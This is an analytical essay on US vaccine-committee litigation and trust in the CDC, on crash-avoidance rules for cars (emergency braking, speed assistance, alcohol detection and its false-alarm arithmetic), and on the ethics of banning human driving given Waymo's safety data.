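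The plaintiffs had made this argument easier for the government. In 2025 the Supreme Court held in *Kennedy v. Braidwood* that a different health panel, whose ratings bind insurers directly, answers to the health secretary, who can remove its members at will. To distinguish the vaccine committee from that panel, the plaintiffs told Murphy that the committee's votes have no effect until the director adopts them. The government replies that, if so, choosing the committee's members has even less effect. The plaintiffs answer that anyone could have predicted what these members would recommend, and the members' record in 2025 bears this out.

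Woodward and Zorn also object that Judge Murphy acted as a credentialing body. An earlier case that allowed courts to enforce the balance rule, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler*, concerned a written policy that kept a whole class of scientists off advisory panels. Murphy had no such policy to review, so he read biographies on the committee's website. He repeatedly wrote that there was "no evidence in the record" of a member's expertise, while accepting that such evidence might exist. The government argues that a gap in the record should have counted against the parties asking for emergency relief, because they have to prove their case. Its lawyers warn that any group unhappy with one of the about one thousand advisory panels could now ask a judge to vet that panel's members.

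That is a serious worry, but the government could have filled the gap by explaining why it chose each person. Murphy noted that the government had relied on the website's summaries. He applied the department's own charter, which Kennedy had signed.

The remedy is harder to defend. Murphy suspended 13 members, though he had found fault with only nine of them. He spared two others only because Kennedy had appointed them after the plaintiffs filed their motion. The government had suggested suspending as many members as necessary to restore balance. Murphy declined, saying that the whole selection process was "tainted" and that he did not want to pick a committee by veto. He also said it would be inappropriate to ban the committee from meeting, but he knew that the suspensions would stop it from meeting.

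The appeals court in Boston heard the case on 6 October 2026. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*, reports that Chief Judge David Barron found no explanation of why the law allowed or justified this relief and could not tell which injury to the plaintiffs the order was meant to prevent. Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* describes the judges as puzzled by several aspects of the order. Their questions suggest that they may narrow the order or send it back for better reasons, though questions at a hearing are a weak guide to the result. Georgetown Law, which tracks the litigation, listed no decision in late October, and none seems to have followed by early December.

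### A committee that cannot meet

The committee's two members could not form a quorum. By the October hearing it had cancelled two meetings and was likely to cancel a third. Its old recommendations still apply, so children can get the same free vaccines as in 2024, but the recommendations are no longer being updated.

In their June motion, Woodward and Zorn describe how that affects new products. The FDA's advisers were about to consider an mRNA flu vaccine. Even if the FDA licensed it, nobody could add it to the schedule, so no federal rule would require insurers to cover it. The same is true of any newly licensed or reformulated vaccine against flu, COVID-19 or RSV (a virus that can be dangerous to babies and old people). The committee normally votes on flu vaccination each June. Murphy's order, read literally, also suspended votes that nobody had challenged, including the 2025 vote recommending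 annual flu shots.

The government has an interest in describing the damage as severe, but its opponents agree with much of that description. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), published for one of the plaintiffs, covers a conference session at which Walensky listed unanswered questions, including whether to give babies an extra, early measles dose during the current outbreak, whether people over 75 need a second RSV vaccination, and whether health workers should have COVID-19 vaccines.

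The two sides dispute who is to blame for the standstill. The order does not stop Kennedy from appointing new members, and the plaintiffs say he could have ended the paralysis at any time by appointing qualified ones. The government answers that they would sue again. There is some evidence for this, since the plaintiffs' lawyer told an interviewer that if more appointments followed, "you can rest assured that we will act". But Kennedy had not tested the government's claim by putting forward a panel of recognised vaccine experts, which the plaintiffs would have found much harder to challenge. His department is taking nominations until 31 December 2026, so a working committee before 2027 is unlikely unless the appeals court intervenes.

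The White House has tried to change vaccine recommendations without the committee. An executive order published on 3 June told the CDC and the committee to update the childhood schedule, which the committee could not do. That month the health department also gave the committee a new charter, which, by Walensky's account, narrows its role in recommending vaccines and puts more weight on other ways of preventing disease. In August a second executive order gave responsibility for federal recommendations to a new task force in the health department and called for separate measles, mumps and rubella vaccines, which Merck stopped selling in the United States in 2009. In *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), KFF expected little immediate effect, because courts had blocked similar moves and states were already setting their own policies. A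 task force would also conflict with Murphy's reading of the law, since Congress specifically named the committee.

Political control can do harm faster than paralysis. A captured or politically directed committee can withdraw a good recommendation in an afternoon, while one that cannot act leaves the existing schedule in place. If that schedule was sound, inaction does little harm in the first months, but the harm grows as new vaccines arrive and diseases change. Murphy expected the suspension to last "a short period", but it is now in its ninth month.

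### Who advises the states instead

States began to replace the committee before the court froze it. In September 2025 California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed the West Coast Health Alliance to issue joint vaccine advice, and several north-eastern states set up a similar group. The next month 15 governors launched the Governors Public Health Alliance. California rewrote its laws to refer to the committee's recommendations as they stood on 1 January 2025, which the state's health department can update. Other states now cite medical societies such as the American Academy of Pediatrics, which publishes its own childhood schedule. By late January 2026 more than half the states had said they would not follow at least some of the new federal advice.

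Arizona's attorney general filed an amicus brief in the lawsuit on behalf of 14 states and Pennsylvania's governor, supporting Murphy's order (Mayes, 2026, *Brief of Amici Curiae States of Arizona, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Maine*).

The Vaccine Integrity Project, based at the University of Minnesota, has taken on part of the work of reviewing vaccine evidence, and it publishes its search methods so that others can check them. Before the hepatitis B vote, it reviewed the research on the birth dose and found no benefit in delaying it. In September 2025 the health insurers' trade association promised that its members would keep covering, until the end of 2026, every vaccine that was on the schedule that month.

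These arrangements have kept vaccines available to most people, a better result than the Philippines had when its dengue programme collapsed. But states cannot add new vaccines to the federal list for Vaccines for Children, and federal law stops them from dictating benefits to employers who insure their own workers, as most large ones do. The insurers' promise was voluntary and will soon expire. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, told the same conference session that the societies lack the resources to replace the committee and called their work a "Band-Aid".

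Medical societies are also less accountable in one way, because the law requires federal advisory committees, but not medical societies, to meet in public and balance their membership. Kennedy calls the paediatricians' advice "corporate-friendly", and the academy does take money from vaccine makers. But its recommendations match what the old federal committee concluded in public, so there is little sign that the money shaped them. If the arrangement lasts for years, though, the societies will decide questions that the old committee never considered, and outsiders will have less to check their advice against.

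The other problem is confusion. A family that moves from California to Florida now gets different official advice, and the split between states mostly follows party lines. Demetre Daskalakis, who resigned from a senior CDC post in August 2025, advised doctors at the conference to check the agency's website against other sources. That is sensible advice for doctors who have the time, but parents are more likely to conclude that the experts disagree, even about vaccines, such as the measles vaccine, that the old committee, the new one and the societies have all continued to recommend routinely.

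### Trust in the CDC

In an April 2020 KFF poll, 83 per cent of Americans trusted the CDC at least a fair amount for reliable information about the coronavirus, including 90 per cent of Republicans and 86 per cent of Democrats. By September the total had dropped to 67 per cent, with trust down 30 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats. Trump was publicly contradicting the agency at the time, and no vaccine existed. Vaccine mandates therefore cannot have caused that first fall, although they may have made a recovery harder.

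KFF's later polls asked about trust in the CDC for vaccine information, so their figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Trust was 63 per cent in September 2023 and about 60 per cent when Trump returned to office. It fell to 50 per cent in September 2025, three months after Kennedy replaced the committee, and to 47 per cent in January 2026, just after O'Neill cut the vaccine schedule. In the January poll, 55 per cent of Democrats and 43 per cent of Republicans trusted the agency, and the Democratic figure was down nine points since September.

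Kennedy gave public trust as his reason for dismissing the committee. By this measure, trust fell among Democrats after the dismissal, and the Republicans who had lost trust in 2020 did not regain it. Polls cannot separate the effect of the new committee from the effects of Monarez's dismissal, the resignations that followed and the measles outbreaks, and trust was already falling nationally.

The fall in trust may be reasonable. Someone who believed the CDC in 2024 because independent experts had reviewed its advice had good reason to believe it less in January 2026, when the advice came from a memo those experts had not seen. Trust also mostly shifted to other sources rather than disappearing. In a September 2025 KFF poll, about seven in ten Americans said they trusted the American Academy of Pediatrics on vaccines, 20 percentage points more than said they trusted the CDC.

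## Emergency braking, speed assistance and alcohol detection in new cars

Three newer devices are meant to prevent crashes, whereas seat belts and airbags reduce injuries once a crash has begun. The newer devices act while someone is still driving, sometimes by mistake. Automatic emergency braking stops a car that is about to hit something. Speed assistance alerts a driver who exceeds the limit. Alcohol detection would stop a drunk person from driving. The United States has a braking rule that does not require compliance until 2029 at the earliest, and Congress has ordered a rule on alcohol detection that has not yet been issued. The European Union has required speed assistance in every new car since July 2024.

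### Automatic emergency braking

Cameras or radar track whatever is ahead of the car. Software estimates how soon the car will hit it, warns the driver, and applies the brakes if the driver does too little.

The first American threshold for automatic emergency braking came from a voluntary agreement in 2016, when the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and NHTSA got 20 carmakers to promise the system in at least 95 per cent of their vehicles. The last of them has now met the final target, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The performance requirement was low. A system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both.

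Automatic emergency braking prevents many crashes. Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS found in 2017 that cars with a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle in front about half as often as the same models without them. A later analysis by carmakers and NHTSA, covering models from 2015 to 2023, found a 49 per cent reduction, with slightly better results for the newest cars than for the oldest.

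The results for pedestrians are weaker. The same analysis found a 9 per cent reduction in frontal crashes with people outside vehicles. Cicchino had found a 27 per cent reduction for pedestrians, but no benefit on unlit roads at night. About three-quarters of American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

#### What standard 127 requires

In 2021 Congress ordered a minimum standard for crash-avoidance technology and left NHTSA to set the numbers. The agency issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 in May 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) lists its main requirements. The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, although the tests at the top of that range assume the driver also brakes. It must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically when a crash is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle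 ahead and 45 mph for a pedestrian.

NHTSA estimated that its automatic emergency braking rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. The lives saved would equal less than 1 per cent of the 39,254 deaths on American roads in 2024. The number is small partly because it counts only the improvement over the systems carmakers were already installing, and partly because rear-end crashes injure far more people than they kill. NHTSA put the cost at about $23 a car.

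Crashes are much harder to prevent at higher speeds. On a dry road, a car braking as hard as it can needs about 7 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 28 metres from 50 mph. To avoid a stationary car, an emergency braking system must start braking about 0.6 seconds before the cars would collide at the lower speed and 1.3 seconds before at the higher one. In the extra time, the vehicle ahead may move off or the driver may steer round it, so a system that brakes early enough to prevent every crash will sometimes brake when there would have been no crash.

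#### False braking

Drivers call false automatic braking "phantom braking." In 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints, and in 2024 it widened another to nearly 3 million Hondas, with reports of 47 crashes and 93 injuries. Complaints are a poor measure of how often false braking happens, because most people never file one and some of those who do may have failed to notice a real hazard.

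Cicchino found that cars with both warning and automatic braking were struck from behind about 20 per cent more often, although cars with simpler systems were struck less often. Some of those extra crashes probably followed correct braking, since a car that stops abruptly for a real obstacle also surprises the driver behind. The halving of frontal collisions easily outweighs the increase, but the driver behind bears an added risk from a device in somebody else's car. That risk should shrink as more of the following cars can brake automatically too.

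Standard 127 includes two tests for false braking. A car must drive over a steel plate in the road and between two parked cars without braking sharply. These tests don't cover the shadows, bridges and bends that trigger false braking in real systems, so a car could pass both and still brake needlessly once a month.

#### The lawsuit and the delay

Within weeks, carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. In November 2024 the agency granted parts of their petitions but did not change the speeds. John Bozzella, president of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, called this "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers, raise prices and do little for safety. The alliance sued on 17 January 2025. The Trump administration took office three days later and obtained a pause in the case while it reviewed the rule. The pause was still in place in April 2026.

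On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 for large makers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. The title of its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading because the old dates stand until the agency finishes the amendment. NHTSA cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. It also asks the public for data on false braking and on whether the requirements are practicable, so the speeds in the rule may be open to change.

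Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of insurers and of consumer and medical organisations, notes that makers already had more than five years to comply, that 90 per cent of new cars have some form of automatic braking, and that the same department is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which depend on the technology. The 90 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of those systems have never been required to stop a car from 50 mph. The comparison with driverless cars is a stronger argument, although those cars carry far more expensive sensors.

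Once every car on the road complies, the technology would save 360 lives a year, which is also the number that one year's new cars would save over their working lives. A two-year delay would therefore lose up to 720 lives, spread over the decades in which those cars are on the road, and fewer if some makers comply early. But nobody has published an estimate of how many people would be hurt by cars that makers rushed to certify.

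The American rule also leaves out cyclists and motorcyclists. According to the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports, a bill that a House committee passed in May 2026 would add them. Europe has required braking for cyclists in all new cars since July 2026.

### Speed assistance in the European Union

The European Parliament and member governments adopted the EU's General Safety Regulation in 2019. It requires intelligent speed assistance in new car models from July 2022 and in every new car from July 2024. A camera reads speed limit signs, often with help from a digital map, and the car compares the limit with its speed.

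Carmakers may choose among four ways for a car to respond when it exceeds the speed limit. It can flash a symbol and then beep, flash a symbol and then vibrate the accelerator pedal, make the pedal push back against the driver's foot, or reduce engine power. The driver can always exceed the limit by pressing the pedal harder. The driver can also switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

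The European Commission set the performance threshold for speed assistance in 2021. The car must show the correct speed limit over at least 90 per cent of the distance in a test drive on several kinds of road. A system that just passes could be wrong for 1,200 kilometres in a year's driving of 12,000. Errors occur because trees and lorries block signs, some signs apply only to an exit lane or at certain hours, and maps go out of date. These errors can trigger warnings for law-abiding drivers when the displayed limit is too low, or leave speeding drivers without a warning when it is too high.

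#### How much the override costs

In 2005 Oliver Carsten of the University of Leeds and Fergus Tate estimated how many fatal crashes speed assistance would prevent in Britain if every car had it and it used fixed speed limits. A limiter that nobody could override would prevent about 37 per cent of fatal crashes. One that the driver could switch on and off would prevent about 19 per cent, and a system that only advised the driver would prevent about 18 per cent. These predictions are based on the relationship between speed and crashes, and no country has tried the strictest version on its whole population. They suggest that letting drivers override the limiter would roughly halve its benefit.

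Carsten and Frank Lai later gave 79 drivers cars with a speed limiter they could override for four months. Extreme speeding fell and drivers kept to more similar speeds. But drivers overrode the limiter most on the roads where it would have done the most good, and the drivers with the most to gain overrode it most often. The people with the most to gain from seat belts are probably also the most likely to ignore belt laws.

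New York City has had better results with speed limiters in its own fleet, where time spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell by 64 per cent. City employees know that their employer can check on their driving, so this is weak evidence of how limiters would affect private drivers.

The Commission expects the whole 2019 package, which also covers emergency braking and other devices, to save more than 25,000 lives by 2038. Speed assistance's contribution is hard to estimate because it depends on how many drivers leave the system on, and good figures for Europe are scarce. Before the rules were final, the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group in Brussels, warned that beeps would annoy drivers into switching the system off. It preferred an accelerator pedal that pushes back, but carmakers may use either, and beeps are cheaper.

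American experience with other devices supports the warning. IIHS researchers checked nearly 1,000 cars that owners had brought to dealerships for service. Front crash prevention was on in 93 per cent of them, but lane-keeping and lane-departure systems were on in only 51 per cent. The braking system rarely activates, while a lane warning may sound several times on an ordinary trip. Speed assistance is more like the lane warning, and drivers can turn it off in a few seconds. But it comes back on at every start, so a driver who dislikes it has to turn it off on each trip, and some will forget or stop bothering. Justice White thought NHTSA had overlooked this inertia in the case of automatic seat belts.

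### Alcohol detection

Alcohol detection could save far more lives than improved braking. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, counts 12,429 deaths in 2023, about 30 per cent of all road deaths, in crashes where at least one driver was over the usual American limit of 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood. The IIHS has estimated that a system that worked perfectly and prevented anyone over the limit from driving would save more than 9,000 lives a year once every car had it, about 25 times the estimate for the braking standard, standard 127.

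Section 24220 of the 2021 infrastructure law called for a rule, due by 15 November 2024, requiring "advanced drunk and impaired driving prevention technology" in new cars. The technology may detect alcohol above the legal limit, infer impairment from how the person drives, or do both. When it detects either, it must "prevent or limit" the car's operation. It must also be passive, which NHTSA takes to mean that the driver doesn't have to do anything, such as blow into a tube, to make it work. Congress chose the blood-alcohol limit but left NHTSA to decide how often the device may be wrong.

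NHTSA missed the deadline. Its early request for information, published in January 2024, drew more than 3,000 comments, but it has yet to propose a rule. The law allows up to three more years, until November 2027, if no standard can meet the normal legal tests for car-safety rules. Makers would then have two to three years to comply, so the technology could not be compulsory in new cars before late 2029.

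Researchers are working on breath sensors that sample the air near the driver, touch sensors that shine light into a finger, and cameras that monitor the driver's eyes and face. A partnership between NHTSA and the car industry has been developing the breath and touch sensors since 2008. In February 2026 no car in production could passively measure whether a driver's blood alcohol was over 0.08, and NHTSA called the error rate near the limit "unacceptably high". The agency also had no settled way to test such a device. A legal standard needs a repeatable procedure, which tests on volunteers who have been drinking can't provide, so the agency has built a prototype that imitates a drunk person's breath.

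#### The false-alarm arithmetic

Suppose 1 trip in 1,000 has an impaired driver, and a device stops 99 per cent of impaired drivers and 0.1 per cent of sober ones. In a million trips, it stops 990 of the 1,000 impaired drivers and 999 of the 999,000 sober ones. Just over half of the drivers it stops are sober, even though it classifies about 99.9 per cent of trips correctly.

The real proportions are worse, at roughly 1 alcohol-impaired trip in 1,800. NHTSA cites 227 billion driving trips a year and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving. The impaired-driving figure is based on self-reports in a survey, so the true rate may be higher. The table keeps the 99 per cent detection rate, which gives about 126 million correct stops a year, and varies the false-alarm rate. The last column assumes about 240 million drivers.

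| Sober trips wrongly stopped | Wrong stops a year | Wrong stops per correct one | How often a sober driver is stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 billion | 18 | Every five or six weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 227 million | 1.8 | About once a year |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23 million | 0.18 | About once in ten years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.3 million | 0.02 | About once in a hundred years |

NHTSA warned that even 99.9 per cent accuracy in alcohol detection could mean "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year. Its own trip count implies more than 200 million, so its estimate was too low. The agency has not decided what accuracy it would require.

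Requiring two positive readings before the car locks would help if the errors were independent. Wrong stops at the 1-in-1,000 rate would fall from 227 million to about 227,000 a year, and the device would still catch 98 per cent of impaired drivers. But many errors would repeat. A sober driver taking drunk friends home would fail both breath tests for the same reason, and someone with an eye condition that the camera misreads as impairment would fail every morning. The harm would then fall repeatedly on a few people, which an average error rate would not show, just as the average airbag figures did not show the harm to children.

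Another option is to set the alarm level higher. About two-thirds of the impaired drivers in fatal crashes have a blood alcohol level of at least 0.15 grams per deciliter, nearly twice the legal limit. A device that reacted only at that level would rarely flag a sober driver and could still prevent a large share of the deaths. But section 24220 specifies the legal limit for devices that measure alcohol, so Congress might have to amend that section.

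Many American courts already order convicted drunk drivers to use a breath-test interlock, which keeps the car from starting until the driver gives a clean breath sample. *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026) comes from Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), which campaigned for section 24220. Some of the people MADD counts would have tested themselves again later and driven sober, or borrowed another car. False alarms matter less with these drivers because more of their trips are impaired. If 1 trip in 50 were impaired, the device in the first example would make 19,800 correct stops per million trips and 980 wrong ones. In *Examining ignition kill switch mandates for technology that isn't ready*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues for alternatives to the universal requirement. Interlocks for offenders are an obvious alternative,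 but they cannot replace the universal requirement because fewer than one in ten drunk drivers in fatal crashes had a drink-driving conviction in the previous five years.

#### The "kill switch" dispute

Opponents call the device a kill switch, and some social media posts have claimed that the government will be able to turn off people's cars from 2027. *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (Hughes, 2026) and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn't Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* reject this claim. Section 24220 does not call for remote control, and no rule implementing it exists. The label is partly true, because the law does require a car that can refuse to drive.

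Republicans in the House have tried several times to block the mandate for impaired-driving technology. In November 2023 an amendment by Thomas Massie of Kentucky to cut off its funding failed by 201 votes to 229, according to The Federalist's *House Republicans Help Dems Preserve 'Kill Switch' Mandate* (2023). Massie tried again on 22 January 2026 and lost by 164 to 268. NOLN's *Effort to Block Impaired-Driving Tech Fails* (2026) reports that 57 Republicans voted against the second amendment. Opponents of the mandate raised concerns about privacy and due process, and supporters cited the lives it would save.

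Support for cutting the funding fell by 37 votes in just over two years, but opponents have kept trying to repeal the section. Chip Roy of Texas and Eric Burlison of Missouri drafted amendments to repeal it in April and May. In July Scott Perry of Pennsylvania pressed for the No Kill Switches in Cars Act, citing privacy and cost (McGreevy, 2026, *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*). In late October, Fix (2026), in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, still treated the law as in effect and stressed the risk that it would strand sober drivers.

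### Override, warnings and data

A designer can make false alarms tolerable by making them rarer or by making each one matter less. An override does the second.

| Requirement | What the car does | What the driver can do | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking, US | Brakes hard | No off switch for ordinary drivers | Sudden stop, possible crash from behind |
| Emergency braking, EU | Brakes hard | Override, or switch off until the next start | Same |
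| Speed assistance, EU | Warns, resists or cuts power | Press harder, or switch off until the next start | A beep or a stiff pedal |
| Alcohol detection, US law | Prevents or limits driving | Law provides no override | A stranded driver |

The 90 per cent accuracy that the EU accepts for reading speed signs would be far too low for a device that locked the car. The law on alcohol detection leaves no obvious room for an override, because a drunk driver would use it. A drunk driver could also ignore a warning, and a warning alone would not satisfy the law, which requires the car to "prevent or limit" driving. The car could limit driving without locking, for example by keeping to a low top speed or delaying the engine start. NHTSA is studying these options, along with a dashboard alert. It is most concerned about impairment detected while the car is moving, because stopping in a traffic lane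 can cause a crash.

Americans are more willing to accept safety technology in cars than the history of the 1974 seat belt interlock might suggest. In an IIHS survey published in 2024, more than 60 per cent of drivers said they would accept a sound and a light when they exceeded the speed limit, and about half would accept a car that made speeding difficult or impossible. A Johns Hopkins survey found that nearly two-thirds of adults supported the alcohol-detection mandate. Few respondents had used either device, and they were not told that an alcohol detector might stop a sober driver once a year.

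Data rules could reduce some of the opposition with little loss of safety. The EU requires systems that monitor drowsy or distracted drivers to process the information inside the car, delete it at once and share it with nobody. Section 24220 has no such clause, and NHTSA lists privacy and cybersecurity among the problems it has yet to solve. An alcohol sensor only has to detect whether the driver is drunk at that moment, so it doesn't need to keep a record, and Congress could copy the European rule without making the device less effective. That would remove the fear that insurers or the police might obtain the readings, but a sober driver whom the sensor wrongly stops from driving would still have no way to appeal.

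The EU was more cautious about alcohol. Its 2019 regulation requires new cars to have a standard connection for an alcohol interlock, so that courts or fleet owners can easily add one, but it leaves the interlock optional.

### The regulator and the carmakers

NHTSA's critics are right that it is slow to issue the rules Congress requires. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that Congress ordered 22 rules between 2012 and 2015 and that the agency had finished six by 2022, all late. Its staff fell from 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026. Section 24220 requires a report at least once a year that includes an expected timeline for the rule it mandates. The latest report came fourteen months after the previous one, reported no material change in the findings, and gave no date where the timeline belonged.

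But faster rulemaking would not have produced a working alcohol rule, because no sensor is ready. The agency's fault here is vagueness, because it uses the phrase "unacceptably high" without saying what false-alarm rate it would accept. If it published a figure, such as one wrong stop per driver in ten years, sensor makers would know what to aim for and the public could debate the number.

Carmakers are right that most current cars cannot meet the braking rule and that unexpected braking can hurt people. The 1974 seat-belt interlock shows the risk of rushing in a device that drivers come to hate. The carmakers' claim that the rule would do little for safety is much weaker, because simpler systems already prevent many crashes. The voluntary agreement deserves credit for putting those systems in nearly every car years before any law required it, although its performance threshold was very low.

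Whether carmakers have captured the regulator depends on whether it lowers the speeds at which automatic braking must work. So far the carmakers have asked a court to set the rule aside, and NHTSA has proposed giving them two more years to comply while keeping the main requirements. If the final amendment lowers the speeds, the Supreme Court's airbag ruling will require NHTSA to show that the evidence on false braking supports the change.

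## Driverless cars and proposals to ban human driving

Emergency braking and speed assistance correct a human driver's mistakes. Some philosophers and legal scholars want the law to go further and ban human driving once machines drive more safely than people. No law anywhere appears to require driverless cars, so the ban is still only a proposal. It has become less hypothetical since 2020, when Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix.

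Engineers grade automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2 the car steers and brakes, but a person has to watch the road the whole time. Waymo's cars are level 4, which means they drive without supervision, but only in certain places and conditions. A level 5 car could drive wherever a person can, and nobody has built one.

### The case for a ban

Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argued in 2017 that selling self-driving cars is unethical as long as human drivers are safer. Once self-driving cars pose less risk to third parties, they wrote, human driving should be illegal because it endangers others unnecessarily. They called a person who still drove then "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". Michael Dorf, an American law professor, had reached the same conclusion in 2016, citing the deaths and serious injuries that a ban would prevent.

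Dorf counts every life saved, including the driver's own, so the argument is partly paternalistic, whereas Sparrow and Howard count only the danger to others. A car that protected its passengers very well but hit more pedestrians could pass Dorf's test but fail theirs.

Bhargava and Berkey give the fullest version in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*. Their principle is that when two ways of doing the same thing work equally well and cost about the same, nobody may choose the one that puts other people at significantly higher risk. This explains why drunk driving is wrong, and they think it will also rule out ordinary driving once driverless cars are as easy to buy as other cars, cost about the same, work as well and endanger others less. They would count even 5 or 10 per cent more risk as significant when it falls on a large population.

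Bhargava and Berkey propose that the state ban the production and sale of new conventional cars. The ban would put the duty on manufacturers, as the airbag rule did, and would work slowly because the average American car is more than 12 years old. They also argue that the usual reasons for compulsory vaccination support a ban, since in both cases someone who refuses a low-burden precaution puts strangers at risk.

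The comparison with vaccination is weaker than it looks, because human drivers do not multiply one another's danger as unvaccinated people do. When measles coverage is near 95 per cent, a few more refusals can let an outbreak grow, so a state has a special reason to pursue the last few per cent. If nine in ten people switched to safer driverless cars, most of the benefit would already be achieved, and a state could then deal with only the most dangerous drivers. North Dakota University System's *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles?* leans towards this view, finding the case for a duty strongest for drunk drivers and for people whose age or illness makes them much riskier than average. A court that now orders a convicted drunk driver to fit an alcohol interlock could one day order them to use a driverless car instead.

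Bhargava and Berkey's conditions do not hold today. Their argument covers only level 5 cars, and the public cannot buy even Waymo's less automated cars. Only the safety condition has much evidence behind it.

### Whether people have a right to drive

Libertarians begin their reply with Mill's harm principle, which they read as letting the state forbid only acts that violate someone's rights. They accept that people have a right not to face significant unnecessary risks, but deny that this right covers trivial ones. For example, a jogger could knock over a pedestrian and could avoid that risk by using a treadmill at home, yet hardly anyone thinks that jogging wrongs pedestrians.

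The reply then compares driving to work with driving for pleasure. Someone who drives to work instead of taking a self-driving car adds only the amount by which a human driver's risk to other people exceeds the self-driving car's. Someone who goes for a pleasure drive instead of watching television adds the full risk of human driving. If the pleasure drive violates nobody's rights, then driving to work cannot either. The risk from any one trip is tiny in both cases, since Americans drove about 93 million miles for each road death in 2014.

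This comparison covers only the size of the risk and leaves out what the driver gains by taking it. Someone who drives for pleasure gains something that watching television at home would not provide. A commuter who would be just as happy in a driverless car gains almost nothing from the extra risk. Someone can therefore accept the Sunday drive and still object to such commuters driving themselves.

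The reply also has to be compatible with laws against drunk driving, so it relies on the claim that alcohol adds far more risk than declining a driverless car does. An NHTSA study of crashes in Virginia Beach found that drivers at the legal limit of 0.08 were about four times as likely to crash as sober ones. If a sober driver's risk is 1, alcohol adds 3. If a driverless car has 82 per cent fewer injury crashes, as Waymo's figures suggest, driving oneself adds 0.82. By this rough comparison, alcohol adds nearly four times as much risk, which supports the reply.

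An ordinary driver is 5.6 times as dangerous as a driverless car, though, which is a larger ratio than that between a driver at the alcohol limit and a sober one. Libertarians who think the state may forbid an added risk of 3 but never one of 0.82 need a reason to draw the line between them, and the reply offers only intuition. Its example of dangerous speeding is a driver doing 150 mph, but speed limits also forbid driving at 40 mph on a 30 mph street.

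The reply is more persuasive about careful drivers. Both X and the 5.6 are averages that include drunk, exhausted and very young drivers. A sober, experienced driver adds less than 0.82 but would lose the same freedom under a ban as the worst driver.

### What Waymo's figures show

Waymo's latest published analysis of its own safety record covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes that injured someone per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82 per cent fewer, or about 183 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 95 per cent fewer, with three where human drivers would have had 58. The figures include crashes regardless of fault and injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo.

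The comparison group is all passenger vehicle drivers in the same counties, on the same kinds of road. Waymo then weights the comparison toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
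| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

San Francisco accounts for 30 per cent of the miles but about 59 per cent of the injury crashes avoided, because the human crash rate there is so high while Waymo's hardly varies between cities. A large error in the San Francisco benchmark would therefore distort the overall figure. The reduction in injury crashes across the other four cities is about 73 per cent.

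Waymo also raises the human rate to account for injury crashes not reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32 per cent of the total. Without that adjustment, the overall reduction is about 74 per cent.

Waymo's cars are new and full of safety equipment, while the human average includes twenty-year-old cars, but this difference explains little of the gap in injury claims. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

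Bad drivers are harder to remove from the average, because nobody records how many miles people drive while drunk or looking at a phone. But if drunk and distracted drivers caused half of all human injury crashes, and taking them off the road left total mileage unchanged, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 64 per cent lower than that of the remaining human drivers.

The analysis leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little to compare, and none of its five cities gets much snow. It does not adjust for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night. It also pools every version of the software, and well over half of the miles date from the most recent year. A year earlier the total was 96 million, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

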